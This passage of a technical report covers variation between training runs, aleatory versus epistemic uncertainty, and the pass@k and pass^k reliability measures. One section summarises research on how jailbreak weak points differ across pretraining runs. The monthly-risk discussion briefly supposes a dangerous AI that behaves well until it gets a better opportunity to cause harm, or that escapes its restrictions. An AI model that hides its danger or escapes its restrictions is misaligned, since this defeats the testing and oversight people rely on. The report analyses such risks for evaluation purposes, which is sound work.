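It's less clear what a developer should do about the differences. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which check a network under specific conditions that matter in use. Heljakka and colleagues object that this handles only problems somebody has already thought of. Jordan's experiments partly support this objection. Across his five collections of ImageNet-style test images, a network's accuracy on one barely predicted its accuracy on another. The main exception was two collections that both contained many sketches, and even there the link was weak. So a network chosen for its accuracy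 on sketches won't necessarily be accurate on unusual settings.

Averaging the outputs of several networks makes the result depend less on any one seed. In Summers and Dinneen's experiments, two single networks disagreed on 10.7% of images, while two groups of ten disagreed on 2.9%. Each group requires ten times as much training as a single network. A method that requires less training saves several versions of the network during one run and averages their outputs, and it lowered disagreement to 6.1%. Neither method helps with inputs that nearly every network gets wrong.

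### Repeated pretraining of language models

Language models first learn to predict text in a long stage called pretraining. Repeating this stage is expensive, so most experiments that do so use small models. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) assembled 50 pretraining runs in *PolyPythias*, with ten seeds for each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Models of the same size mostly reached similar accuracy and passed through the same stages of learning at similar times.

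The models' individual answers matched less well. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa between models trained with different seeds settled at about 0.5. If two models would agree on 25% of questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5%. Models this small guess at many questions, so larger models may agree more.

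Two runs, both among the ten with 410 million weights, had unusual accuracy for their size, and their prediction error had suddenly jumped during training. Developers can see such a jump while a run is in progress, but they can't see in the same way whether a model has learned a shortcut.

### Safety behaviour across seeds

Developers give language models further training, called post-training, partly so that the models refuse harmful requests. People try to get round this with jailbreaks, which disguise or reframe such requests. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) asked whether a second pretraining run would produce a model with the same weak points.

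Researchers took models with a billion weights that others had pretrained on 25 different collections of text, with three seeds for each collection. They gave two copies of each model the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. They calculated how often each model failed to refuse each prompt and correlated these rates between pairs of models, after correcting for the randomness of sampling, which would otherwise make two identical models appear to differ.

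| What the two models had in common | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same text, but different pretraining seeds | 0.811 |
| Neither the text nor the pretraining seed | 0.779 |

A new pretraining run changed the weak points much more than new safety training did, and changing the text as well made little further difference. The same gap appeared in models with 150 million and 300 million weights, with other safety data, and when two authors labelled 1,200 responses by hand.

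A correlation of 0.811 is still high. All the models tended to refuse the plainest requests and to fail on the strongest jailbreaks. On the 10% of prompts that worked best against one model, a model trained on the same text in another run failed only about 7% less often. But the most effective of 91 jailbreak methods stayed the most effective in 27% of pairs after a new pretraining run, compared with 67% after new safety training. Testing one model can therefore miss the worst weakness of a retrained version.

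The text mattered more for how often a model failed overall. It accounted for 49% of the differences in average failure rates, the pretraining run for 32% and the order of the safety training for 19%, although the margins of error are wide.

Chang and colleagues also repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, on different hardware. The new models were barely more similar to the original, or to each other, than models trained with different seeds were. This fits Summers and Dinneen's finding that the smallest difference in arithmetic can change the trained model nearly as much as a new seed does. Recording the seed is therefore not enough to recreate a model's weak points, and preserving them unchanged requires saving the weights.

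In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers repeated each fine-tuning procedure with five seeds. Every procedure made the model more harmful. In the most extreme case, its harmfulness score was 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed. Variation in training and the random sampling of answers both contributed to this gap.

Researchers often lack the resources to repeat the training. *SHARD* (2026), a paper on a safety method of the same name, trained each model once and sampled its answers to 50 prompts five times. The results hardly changed, but the paper acknowledges that resampling is no substitute for retraining. In terms of F(x, w, s, e), it varied the sampling draw s and kept the weights w fixed.

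Little of this evidence covers language models trained by reinforcement learning, which many developers use in post-training. Chang and colleagues stopped before that stage. Reinforcement learning could increase the differences between runs, because the model learns from its own answers, so a different answer early in training changes the answers it learns from later.

### The largest models

Repeated pretraining becomes rare as models grow. Van der Wal and colleagues list earlier collections, in which the largest models are ten unreleased versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights each. No developer appears to have published complete, repeated training runs for a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time).

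Developers can repeat post-training more easily than pretraining, but Chang and colleagues' results suggest that this would reveal only a small part of the variation in a model's weak points. Whether their result holds for models hundreds of times larger than those they tested is unknown. The gap between pretraining runs was somewhat smaller at a billion weights than at 300 million, but three small sizes are too few to extrapolate that far.

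## Whether training randomness is chance or missing knowledge

A shop that uses a trained network has one of the many sets of weights that training could have produced. Suppose one training run in 100 produces a network with a serious defect. The manager might call this a 1% risk, which could mean either a risk that the shop takes again with every order or uncertainty about whether its network has the defect, which was settled when training ended. The two meanings lead to very different forecasts for a year of orders.

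### Two meanings of a probability

Risk analysts distinguish aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance outcomes drawn anew each time, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing something already fixed. Fox and Ulkumen (2011) find both ideas in the work of Blaise Pascal. He helped work out how players should divide the stakes of an interrupted game of chance, and later treated belief in God as a bet on something that is either true or false.

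Many practical questions involve both kinds. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) gives the example of a detector that sometimes raises false alarms. Researchers can reduce their epistemic uncertainty by studying the detector to learn its false-alarm rate, but even if they know the rate, they can't tell whether a false alarm will come today.

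Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, made the same distinction with different words. They called the result of repeated trials a "frequency" and a degree of belief a "probability". Someone about to toss an unfamiliar coin can answer two questions about it. The chance of heads on the next toss is a single number. The share of heads in the next 10,000 tosses calls for a curve, p(φ), that spreads the person's belief over every possible frequency φ. The first answer follows from the second:

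P(heads on the next toss) = ∫ φ p(φ) dφ.

Nobody can recover the curve from the single number. A 1% risk of failure on the next order could come from a model that is certain to fail on 1% of orders, or from a 1% chance of having a model that fails on every order.

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) argue in *Aleatory or epistemic?* that whether an uncertainty is aleatory or epistemic depends on the analyst's model and purpose. They call it epistemic if the analyst sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not, so the label can change. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, an ICLR blog post, applies their argument to a chatbot given an unclear question. The uncertainty is irreducible if the chatbot has to answer at once, but reducible if it can ask the user what they meant.

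### After the seed has been drawn

For a shop that uses one model, the input x, the sampling draw s and the serving conditions e take new values with each order, so uncertainty about them is mostly aleatory. This reasoning does not apply to the weights w, which stay the same from order to order.

1. The developer trains the network with some seed and saves the resulting weights in a file.
2. Every server that runs the model loads a copy of this file, so restarting the agent or adding 1,000 servers doesn't change w.
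3. The model's probability of failure on demand, averaged over the other three quantities, is therefore a single number, p(w). It stays the same from order to order unless the orders or the way the shop runs the model change.
4. Nobody knows p(w) exactly. This is ignorance about something fixed, and testing can reduce it.

A developer who can read every weight in the file can still be missing knowledge about the network, because the weights only specify a calculation, and the developer doesn't know its results before carrying it out. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible messages of 20 tokens, so nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of them. Two people with identical copies of the file can also reasonably hold different beliefs about it, if one of them has seen the network fail on foreign-currency orders. Kaplan and Garrick describe risk as relative to the observer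 in this way. Their example is a man in Los Angeles who would have said that reaching into his mailbox was perfectly safe, because he didn't know that other people had put a rattlesnake in it.

Seismologists have a similar problem, since the ground shakes differently in different places, partly because of the rock and soil beneath them. Analysts who make the ergodic assumption treat these differences as if they were chance variation at one place from one earthquake to the next. But the ground under a particular building stays much the same. *Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis without the Ergodic Assumption* therefore proposes to count only what varies over time as aleatory, whatever model the analyst uses. An engineer who treats differences between training runs as variation between one model's orders makes the same assumption.

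### Shared weights as a common cause

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warn that epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on each other, and that an analyst who mislabels the uncertainty may overlook this. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of having a defect that makes it fail on 1% of tasks, and otherwise never fails. It fails on any given task with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. It fails on two different tasks with probability 0.01 × 0.01², or one in a million. If the two results were independent, that probability would be 0.0001², or one in 100 million.

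In general, for two tasks drawn independently,

P(both fail) = E[p(w)²] = (E[p(w)])² + Var(p(w)).

This is Eckhardt and Lee's equation for coincident failures with the roles of inputs and programs swapped. One program receives two inputs, and the average is over the weights that training might have produced.

In the example, a single failure reveals that the model has the defect. The probability of failure on the next task rises from 0.01% to 1% for every copy of the model, including copies in other shops, because they all share the same weights. If everyone already knew p(w), they would learn nothing new about the next task from one failure, and the results would be independent again. The more trained networks differ, the stronger the dependence. In the experiments with repeated training, networks differed very little in average accuracy on familiar images but a great deal on some unusual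 inputs.

Structural engineers often handle such cases with two layers of probability. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, give the example of a structure with an average strength of 50 and an average load of 20, with standard deviations of 10 and 4. If those four figures are exact, and strength and load follow bell curves, the probability that the load exceeds the strength is 0.27%. This inner layer describes chance. In practice, engineers estimate the four figures from limited data, so an outer layer describes their beliefs about the figures, and 0.27% becomes one possible value among many. For the shop, p(w) belongs to the inner layer and doubt about w to the outer one. Li and colleagues report that many authors still mix the two layers, although the theory is well understood.

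### A 5% risk every month

Suppose someone believes that running a certain AI system for a month has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. For five years, they might calculate

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95,

or a 95% chance of catastrophe. This is correct only if the risk in each month is 5% however many months have already passed safely.

The 5% could instead be doubt about whether the system is dangerous at all. If it is, the catastrophe happens in the first month, and if it isn't, it never does. The risk is then 5% after one month and still 5% after 60. Running more copies doesn't increase it, because they are all dangerous or all safe. Systems that may be dangerous but don't necessarily cause harm at once fall between these two cases.

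| Time in use | Independent 5% risk each month | 5% chance that the system is dangerous and causes a catastrophe at once | 10% chance that the system is dangerous, with a 50% risk each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 12 months | 46% | 5% | 10% |
| 60 months | 95% | 5% | 10% |

A safe first month also means something different in each case. With independent risks, the second month is as dangerous as the first. In the all-or-nothing case, a safe first month shows that the system is safe. In the last case, the chance that the system is dangerous falls from 10% to 5.3%, so the risk in the second month is 2.6%. A safe month is weaker evidence of safety if a dangerous system might behave well until it gets a better opportunity to cause harm.

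Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, notes that there is little empirical evidence about AI catastrophes, so experts often give their best guesses as probabilities. A guess of 5% a month therefore probably includes a lot of doubt about what kind of system is involved. Raising 0.95 to the 60th power treats that doubt as a measured monthly rate.

Calculating how a risk grows over time requires knowing whether failures are independent, which the labels "aleatory" (due to chance) and "epistemic" (due to missing knowledge) don't establish by themselves. A chance event may happen only once, so if the random start of training decides whether a system is dangerous, the risk is due to chance but doesn't grow with time in use. Similarly, much of the risk from new hardware or software comes when engineers first switch it on.

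Missing knowledge can also produce a risk that grows with the number of questions asked. A fixed network that doesn't sample its answers might get 1% of all possible questions wrong, without anyone knowing which ones. Whether it fails on a particular question is already determined, but a user who asks 100 unrelated questions has a 63% chance of getting at least one wrong answer (1 − 0.99^100). This is because each question is a fresh draw from the demand profile, as in the classical theory of software reliability.

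A person can also hold both kinds of belief. Suppose they think there is a 5% chance that the system is dangerous from the start, and otherwise a 0.1% risk each month that it becomes dangerous, for example by escaping its restrictions. The total risk is 5.1% after one month and about 10.5% after 60. Forecasters can avoid some of the confusion by estimating the risk over the whole period of use. A monthly figure is still useful to someone who plans to run a system only briefly.

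### Updating on 500 clean tests

Kaplan and Garrick show how to reduce epistemic uncertainty about a particular machine. To estimate how often a turbine at one power plant will shut down unexpectedly, they start from general engineering knowledge and the records of similar plants, then use Bayes' theorem to update the estimate with the plant's own record. A developer can do the same for a network, starting from other networks trained with the same recipe.

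Suppose again that one training run in 100 produces a defect that makes the network fail on 1% of tasks, and that the other networks never fail. The developer tests one network on 500 tasks drawn independently from the demand profile, and it succeeds on all of them. A defective network would do this with probability 0.99^500 ≈ 0.0066, and a sound network certainly would. The probability of the defect is now

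(0.01 × 0.0066) / (0.01 × 0.0066 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 0.00007,

or about 0.007%. It was one in 100 before the tests and is now about one in 15,000.

Most of this confidence comes from the developer's starting assumptions that 99% of networks never fail and that the rest fail on exactly 1% of tasks. By the formula for failure-free tests, 500 successes alone rule out only failure rates of about 0.6% or more, with 95% confidence. The same 500 tests are much weaker evidence against rarer failures.

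| Share of tasks on which a defective network fails | Probability of the defect after 500 clean tests |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.007% |
| 0.1% | 0.61% |
| 0.01% | 0.95% |

The calculation fails if the tests don't include the inputs that trigger the defect. Suppose the defect affects only foreign-currency orders, which make up 1% of real orders, and the developer tests the network only on domestic orders. Defective and sound networks both pass every test, so the probability of the defect stays at 1% however many tests the developer runs.

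Developers usually aren't sure whether their tests cover the triggers. If they think there is a 10% chance that the tests miss the triggers entirely, 500 clean results lower the probability of the defect only to about 0.11%, 16 times the earlier figure. More tests of the same kind can never bring it below 0.10%, so developers would gain more from checking what the tests leave out.

Kaplan and Garrick apply the same method to accidents that nobody has thought of. They group these into an "other" category and use the fact that none has yet happened at any plant as evidence about how often they occur. For a newly trained network, most of the available experience comes from other networks, so its value as evidence depends on how similar those networks are to the new one.

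### The case for treating training as chance

Before training, nobody knows what the seed will produce, and a developer choosing a recipe needs to know how often that recipe produces defective networks. The seed is also a repeated chance event for a developer that retrains often. If each network has an independent 1% chance of a defect, a developer that trains a new one every week has a 1 − 0.99^52, or 41%, chance of at least one defective network in a year, compared with 1% for a developer that keeps one network all year.

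Both developers can expect an average of 0.52 weeks a year with a defective network. The first will probably have at most one such week, while the second has a small chance of 52 in a row. Testing also helps the first developer less, because each new network has its own 1% chance of the defect.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, treat even a finished program as a result of chance. They consider a two-channel safety system, such as the Sizewell B reactor's protection system, that fails to act only if both channels fail. Channel A is complex and will sometimes fail, while channel B is so simple that it may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail. Although a finished channel B either is or isn't perfect, Littlewood and Rushby regard it as a random draw, as Eckhardt and Lee did, with probability p_B of being imperfect. If p_A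 is the probability that A fails on a random demand, the probability that the system fails is at most p_A × p_B.

They treat doubt about the values of p_A and p_B as epistemic, and this doubt reintroduces dependence between the channels. Suppose an assessor thinks the developers are equally likely to be careful, with p_A = 0.0001 and p_B = 0.001, or careless, with p_A = 0.001 and p_B = 0.01. Multiplying the average values gives about 3 in a million, but averaging the two products gives about 5 in a million. The first result is lower because it doesn't account for careless work affecting both channels.

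Littlewood and Rushby admit that p_B is a little harder to interpret as a frequency in the world. This is easier for neural networks, at least small ones, because a developer can train 100 networks with the same recipe and count how many are defective. A shop that uses one of these networks can take the defective fraction as its initial probability that the network is defective, then update that probability by testing the network. The two views are therefore compatible, because chance describes how often the recipe produces defective networks, while missing knowledge describes the shop's uncertainty about the one it uses.

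Someone might still object that no chance is involved even before training. Once the developer has chosen seed 42, the training run is a calculation with a fixed result, apart from small differences in hardware arithmetic. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023) make a similar point about rolling a die in *Sources of Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. A National Academies panel on earthquake hazard concluded that the division between chance and missing knowledge is ambiguous unless one accepts that all uncertainty is fundamentally epistemic, meaning that it comes from missing knowledge.

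Analysts can check whether this ambiguity matters by seeing if the classification changes their decision. PNNL, a US government laboratory, studied a deterministic model of nuclear plant safety and examined whether the conclusions depended on how analysts classified each uncertainty. A developer comparing the 41% and the 1% needs to know how many networks it will train, but doesn't need to decide whether a seed is truly random.

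### Conflicting definitions in machine learning

Machine learning researchers usually write "aleatoric" instead of "aleatory", and they often ask a different question from risk analysts, who want to know whether the system will fail. They may want to know how well anyone could predict the correct answer, for instance when a blurred photograph could show either a van or a truck. Gruber and colleagues define aleatoric uncertainty as the variance of the correct answer for a given input, and all other uncertainty in prediction as epistemic. Under this definition, uncertainty from training seeds is epistemic. Taken literally, the definition also makes uncertainty from a language model's sampling draws epistemic, although a risk analyst would call the draws chance.

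The meaning of "knowledge" has also changed. According to Gruber and colleagues, it once included expert knowledge, additional measurements and a better choice of model. As deep neural networks spread, researchers came to assume that the network was flexible enough and that the only missing knowledge was the right weights, which more training data would supply. In *JUCAL* (2026), for example, epistemic uncertainty is expected to shrink as training data grows.

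*Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks* (2023) classifies the effects of initial weights and data order as epistemic uncertainty, which it calls "procedural variability", but notes that they remain even with infinite data. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) also counts seeds as epistemic and measures their effect separately from the data's. It resamples the training data many times and trains several networks on each version. Differences between networks trained on the same version come from the training procedure, while differences between versions come from the data.

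Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, treat the seed as an extra input to the training method and count it as part of the data, so a new seed is like a new sample of examples. They argue that the field uses "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for many different quantities. In their view, researchers should derive a measure of uncertainty from the decision somebody has to make and how bad it would be to get it wrong.

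Definitions of epistemic uncertainty can conflict sharply. In an example from ICLR Blogposts, training has left only two plausible models, one certain that the answer is yes and the other certain that it is no. Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty by how much the plausible models disagree would call it maximal, while those who define it by how many models remain plausible would call it close to zero.

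Measurements don't separate the two kinds cleanly either. The same post reports that Mucsányi and colleagues tested 12 methods that estimate both and found rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 between the two estimates. *Position* (2025) examines whether a lack of data distorts the aleatoric estimate, which is one possible reason for the correlations. It compares estimates from five networks trained on about 1.2 million observations with those from networks trained on 1% of them.

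A claim that some method "reduces epistemic uncertainty" may therefore mean only that predictions vary less between training seeds. A shop can't learn from such a claim whether its current network has the defect.

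## Sampled answers and repeated attempts: pass@k in 2021, pass^k in 2024

A shop can learn more about its network's weights by testing the network. But if the network samples its answers, even a shop that knew the weights completely could not be sure the next answer will be right, because each attempt uses a new sampling draw s.

### From scores to probabilities

The softmax formula converts a language model's scores for the possible next tokens, z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on, into probabilities at temperature T:

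P(token i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

The exponential function makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. Three of the tokens in Hydari and Iqbal's support-agent example have scores of 2.5, 1.35 and 1. At T = 1, their exponentials are 12.18, 3.86 and 2.72, which add up to 18.76. If these were the only tokens, the first would have a probability of 12.18/18.76, or 64.9%.

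| Next token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 87.0% | 64.9% | 49.1% |
| Escalate the case to a person | 1.35 | 8.7% | 20.6% | 27.7% |
| Ask a clarifying question | 1 | 4.3% | 14.5% | 23.2% |

The ratio between two probabilities depends only on the gap between their scores and on the temperature. At T = 1, the agent is 3.2 times as likely to look up the order as to escalate the case. Halving the temperature squares this ratio, to about 10, and doubling it reduces the ratio to its square root, about 1.8. At T = 0.1, the first token has a probability of 99.999%. The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so software usually handles that setting separately.

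Developers can also cut off unlikely tokens with top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen share. With a share of 80% and T = 1, the agent in the example would look up the order 76% of the time, escalate 24% of the time and never ask a clarifying question.

### A failure probability for a single input

For an ordinary program, F(x) is either 0 or 1. A model that samples has a per-input failure probability, q(x), which can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The probability of a complete answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed from the text before it, and q(x) is the total probability of all the answers that count as failures. There are far too many possible answers to add up, so testers estimate q(x) by making repeated attempts and counting the failures. In the classical formula for the probability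 of failure on demand, q(x) takes the place of F(x):

pfd = Σ Q(x) · q(x).

Lowering the temperature makes a model more consistent, including in its mistakes. If the agent in the table should have escalated the case, it makes the right choice 27.7% of the time at T = 2, 8.7% at T = 0.5 and never at T = 0.

### pass@k: at least one success

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced Codex, an OpenAI model that writes Python programs. They tested it on 164 short programming problems. They wrote these by hand because the public code used to train the model already contained solutions to many existing problems. The problems had an average of 7.7 unit tests each, which run a program on chosen inputs and check its outputs. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem.

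Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each. With 100 attempts per problem, it produced at least one correct program for 70.2%. "Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" gives the probability that a single attempt succeeds for three of the problems, and the other columns are calculated from those probabilities.

| Problem | One attempt | At least one of 10 | At least one of 100 |
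|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to every number in a list | 90% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Add up the odd numbers in even positions | 17% | 84% | nearly 100% |
| Undo a code that shifts letters around in groups of three | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |

The measure behind these figures is pass@k, which Chen and colleagues took from a 2019 paper by Kulal and colleagues. Let p = 1 − q be the chance of success in one attempt at a particular task. If the attempts are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Averaging over tasks gives

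pass@k = E[1 − (1 − p)^k].

The exact value of p is unknown, so pass@k has to be estimated. Kulal and colleagues made k attempts at each problem and counted the problems with at least one success, but this count can vary a lot from one test to the next. Chen and colleagues instead made n attempts at each problem, with n larger than k, and calculated the probability that k of them chosen at random would include at least one success.

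1. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k attempts out of n.
2. If c attempts succeeded, n − c failed, so C(n − c, k) of these selections contain only failures. This number is zero if there are fewer than k failures.
3. The share of selections with at least one success is therefore 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k).

With 2 successes in 10 attempts and k = 5, the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. It is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many repetitions of the whole test. Any k of the n attempts are independent, so the probability that they all fail is (1 − p)^k. The expected fraction of selections containing only failures is therefore also (1 − p)^k.

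One shortcut is to substitute the observed success rate, c/n, for p in the formula. In the example this gives 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%, which is too low. The shortcut in effect puts each attempt back before drawing the next, so it can draw the same failure twice when a different attempt might have succeeded. Chen and colleagues found that the estimate is still too low even when n is more than five times k, and that a model can seem to improve merely because testers made more attempts.

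The Codex evaluation used n = 200 and values of k up to 100. The number of ways to choose 100 attempts out of 200 has 59 digits, so the evaluation software multiplies a series of simple fractions instead. Fewer attempts may be enough. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) calculates the largest possible sampling error and concludes that two to four times k attempts give a stable estimate.

The attempts must be independent and concern the same task. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises treating one program's test cases as if they were separate attempts. A program that passes nine of its ten test cases counts as one failed attempt. With agents, testers also have to restore the database before each attempt.

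### When a test can pick the good attempt

Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score of a system that makes k attempts and then has an "oracle" pick the best one. In programming, the unit tests can be the oracle. Failed attempts use computing time but do no harm, because a developer can throw them away.

Their results also show that the gain from repeated attempts depends heavily on the oracle. Codex-S, a version of Codex trained further on correct functions, solved 37.7% of the problems in one attempt. With 100 attempts, it solved 77.5% when the researchers used the unit tests to pick a program, but 44.5% when they picked the one whose tokens had the highest average log-probability. About five-sixths of the gain therefore disappeared without the tests. The 77.5% figure also depends on using the same tests to pick a program and to grade it. A developer with weaker tests could pick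 a wrong program that passes them.

A high pass@k can also require a temperature that makes single attempts worse. For one of the smaller Codex models, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100 attempts. For the support agent that should have escalated the case, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 would increase the probability of escalating at least once in ten attempts from 60% to 96%. But if looking up the order were the right action, the same change would cut the agent's success rate in a single attempt from 87% to 49%.

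### pass^k: success every time

A customer who asks for a refund does not want ten different refunds to choose from. For such work, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k") with *τ-bench* in 2024. It is the probability that all k attempts at the same task succeed, averaged over tasks:

pass^k = E[p^k].

The pass^k estimator follows from the same counting argument. Of the C(n, k) ways to choose k attempts, C(c, k) contain only successes, so the estimate for one task is C(c, k)/C(n, k). When k = 1, both pass@k and pass^k equal the ordinary success rate.

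The best agent in the original experiments used GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model. It succeeded on 61.2% of attempts at the 115 retail tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%. If every task had had the same chance of success, pass^8 would have been 0.612^8, or about 2%, so some tasks must have been much easier for the agent than others.

The agent ran at temperature 0 and the language model that played the shopper ran at temperature 1. Most of the variation between attempts probably came from the shopper's wording. Yao and colleagues intended this, since they wanted to know whether an agent could handle the same request however the shopper phrased it.

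The researchers also used repeated attempts to find faulty tasks. They ran each retail task more than 40 times with an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo and inspected the tasks that it rarely or never solved. When they later examined 40 failures of the GPT-4o agent, they traced four to typing errors or ambiguities in the shopper's instructions. If such a fault makes success impossible, the task counts as a failure at every k, however reliable the agent is.

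### Two agents that both score 80%

Suppose agent A has an 80% chance of success on every task. Agent B always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the other 20%. Agent C always succeeds on half of the tasks and has a 60% chance on the rest. All three succeed on 80% of single attempts.

| Agent | pass^1 = pass@1 | pass^2 | pass^8 | pass@2 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 64% | 17% | 96% | 99.9997% |
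| B | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| C | 80% | 68% | 51% | 92% | 99.97% |

Agent B's failures behave like Bohrbugs. Retrying doesn't help, but a shop can learn which requests the agent gets wrong and send them to an employee. Agent A can fail on any kind of request, but if somebody notices the failure, retrying a few times almost always fixes it. Agents A and C have almost identical pass@8 scores, but C is three times as likely to get a task right eight times in a row. Evaluators therefore need pass@8 to measure how often an agent succeeds at least once in eight attempts, and pass^8 to measure how often it succeeds in all eight.

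One attempt per task isn't enough to distinguish these agents. A second attempt helps, because B's two results always match, while A's differ on 32% of tasks. With n attempts per task, testers can estimate only the averages of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ. Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that such data generally can't determine pass@k for any k above n, even with unlimited tasks. A forecast of pass@1000 from 100 attempts per task therefore depends on an assumption about how difficulty varies between tasks.

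### Why pass^k exceeds the power of the average

Let μ be the average success rate, E[p]. Agent A's pass^k equals μ^k, and no agent with the same average can do worse. The graph of p^k curves upwards, so it never falls below the straight line that touches it at p = μ:

p^k ≥ μ^k + k·μ^(k−1)·(p − μ).

Averaging both sides over the tasks removes the last term, because the average of p − μ is zero. What remains is

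pass^k ≥ μ^k.

For k of 2 or more, the two sides are equal only if every task has the same p. When k = 2, their difference is the variance of p, as in Eckhardt and Lee's equation for two programs that fail together. Since p lies between 0 and 1, p^k is never larger than p, so pass^k is at most μ. Agent B reaches this limit. By the same argument applied to failures, pass@k lies between μ and 1 − (1 − μ)^k.

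Gupta (*ReliabilityBench*, 2025) writes that pass^k equals the k-th power of pass^1 if attempts are independent, and attributes deviations to "stochastic coupling". This is correct for a single task, but across tasks, the average pass^k can differ widely from the k-th power of the average pass^1 even when every attempt is independent, as it does for agent B.

### Estimates from ten attempts

If an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts at a task, its observed success rate gives a pass^8 estimate of about 0.8^8, or 17%. The unbiased estimate is C(8, 8)/C(10, 8) = 1/45, or 2.2%. The gap mainly reflects how hard it is to estimate the chance of eight successes in a row from only ten attempts.

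In the table, the true chance of success, p, is assumed to be 80%, so the true pass^8 is 16.8%. The Bayesian estimate is the average of p^8 over the distribution obtained by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely and then updating on the ten results.

| Successes in 10 attempts | How often this happens | Unbiased estimate | (c/10)^8 | Bayesian estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
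| 10 | 10.7% | 100% | 100% | 57.9% |
| 9 | 26.8% | 20% | 43.0% | 32.2% |
| 8 | 30.2% | 2.2% | 16.8% | 17.0% |
| 7 | 20.1% | 0% | 5.8% | 8.5% |
| 6 or fewer | 12.1% | 0% | at most 1.7% | at most 4.0% |
| Average over many tests | | 16.8% | 28.7% | 22.1% |

The unbiased estimate is right on average, but with ten attempts its standard deviation for a single task is 30 percentage points. With 20 attempts it is still 18 points, according to an exact formula that Milletarì and Kundu (2026) derive in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. These errors largely cancel out over many tasks, so the average over 100 such tasks with ten attempts each would have a standard deviation of 3 points. The bias in (c/10)^8 does not cancel out, because it has the same direction for every task.

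Some researchers still prefer to raise the observed success rate to the k-th power, because the unbiased estimate is zero for any task with fewer than k successes. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko et al., 2026) does this with 20 attempts per task, and reports that the best agent fell from 66.5% in one attempt to a pass^20 of 47.5%. A task with 19 successes contributes 0.95^20, or 36%, under this formula and zero under the unbiased one, so scores from the two are not comparable.

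*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing pass@k with a Bayesian estimate of the success rate and a credible interval, which is a range that contains the true rate with a stated probability. After 8 successes in 10 attempts at one task, the estimate is 75% and the 95% interval runs from 48% to 94%. Testers should not declare one model better than another while the models' intervals overlap.

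In a test of eleven models on one mathematics competition, with 80 attempts per question, this method needed an average of 44 attempts to reach a stable ranking, compared with about 70 for pass@k. However, the researchers treated the ranking by average accuracy after all 80 attempts as the correct one. This favored their method, which always ranks models exactly as average accuracy does if every success rate is assumed equally likely at the start. The method would also rank agents A and B as equal. Its credible interval is useful, but it describes uncertainty about the average success rate and doesn't show how success is spread over the tasks.

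### More attempts or more tasks

Testers usually want to know how an agent will do on tasks beyond those in the test. If they draw m tasks at random and make n attempts at each, the variance of the measured success rate is

Var(p)/m + E[p(1 − p)]/(m·n).

The first term comes from the choice of tasks and the second from luck in the attempts. With 100 tasks and one attempt each, the standard error is 4 percentage points for both agent A and agent B. Eight attempts per task reduce it to 1.4 points for A, which has the same chance of success on every task. For B it stays at 4 points, because B gets the same result every time it repeats a task.

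Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts each and found a success rate of 48%. The correct standard error was 7.3 points, but treating the 400 attempts as separate tasks gave 2.5 points, about a third of that. The same mistake can make a small difference between two agents look like a real one.

### Eight attempts are not eight customers

Pass^8 describes eight attempts at one task, but eight customers usually bring eight different tasks. A pass^8 of 80% therefore doesn't mean an 80% chance that the next eight customers will all get the right refund. If their requests are independent draws from the demand profile, each succeeds with probability μ, so all eight succeed with probability μ^8. This is 17% for agent A and also for agent B, since any of the eight requests could be one that B always gets wrong.

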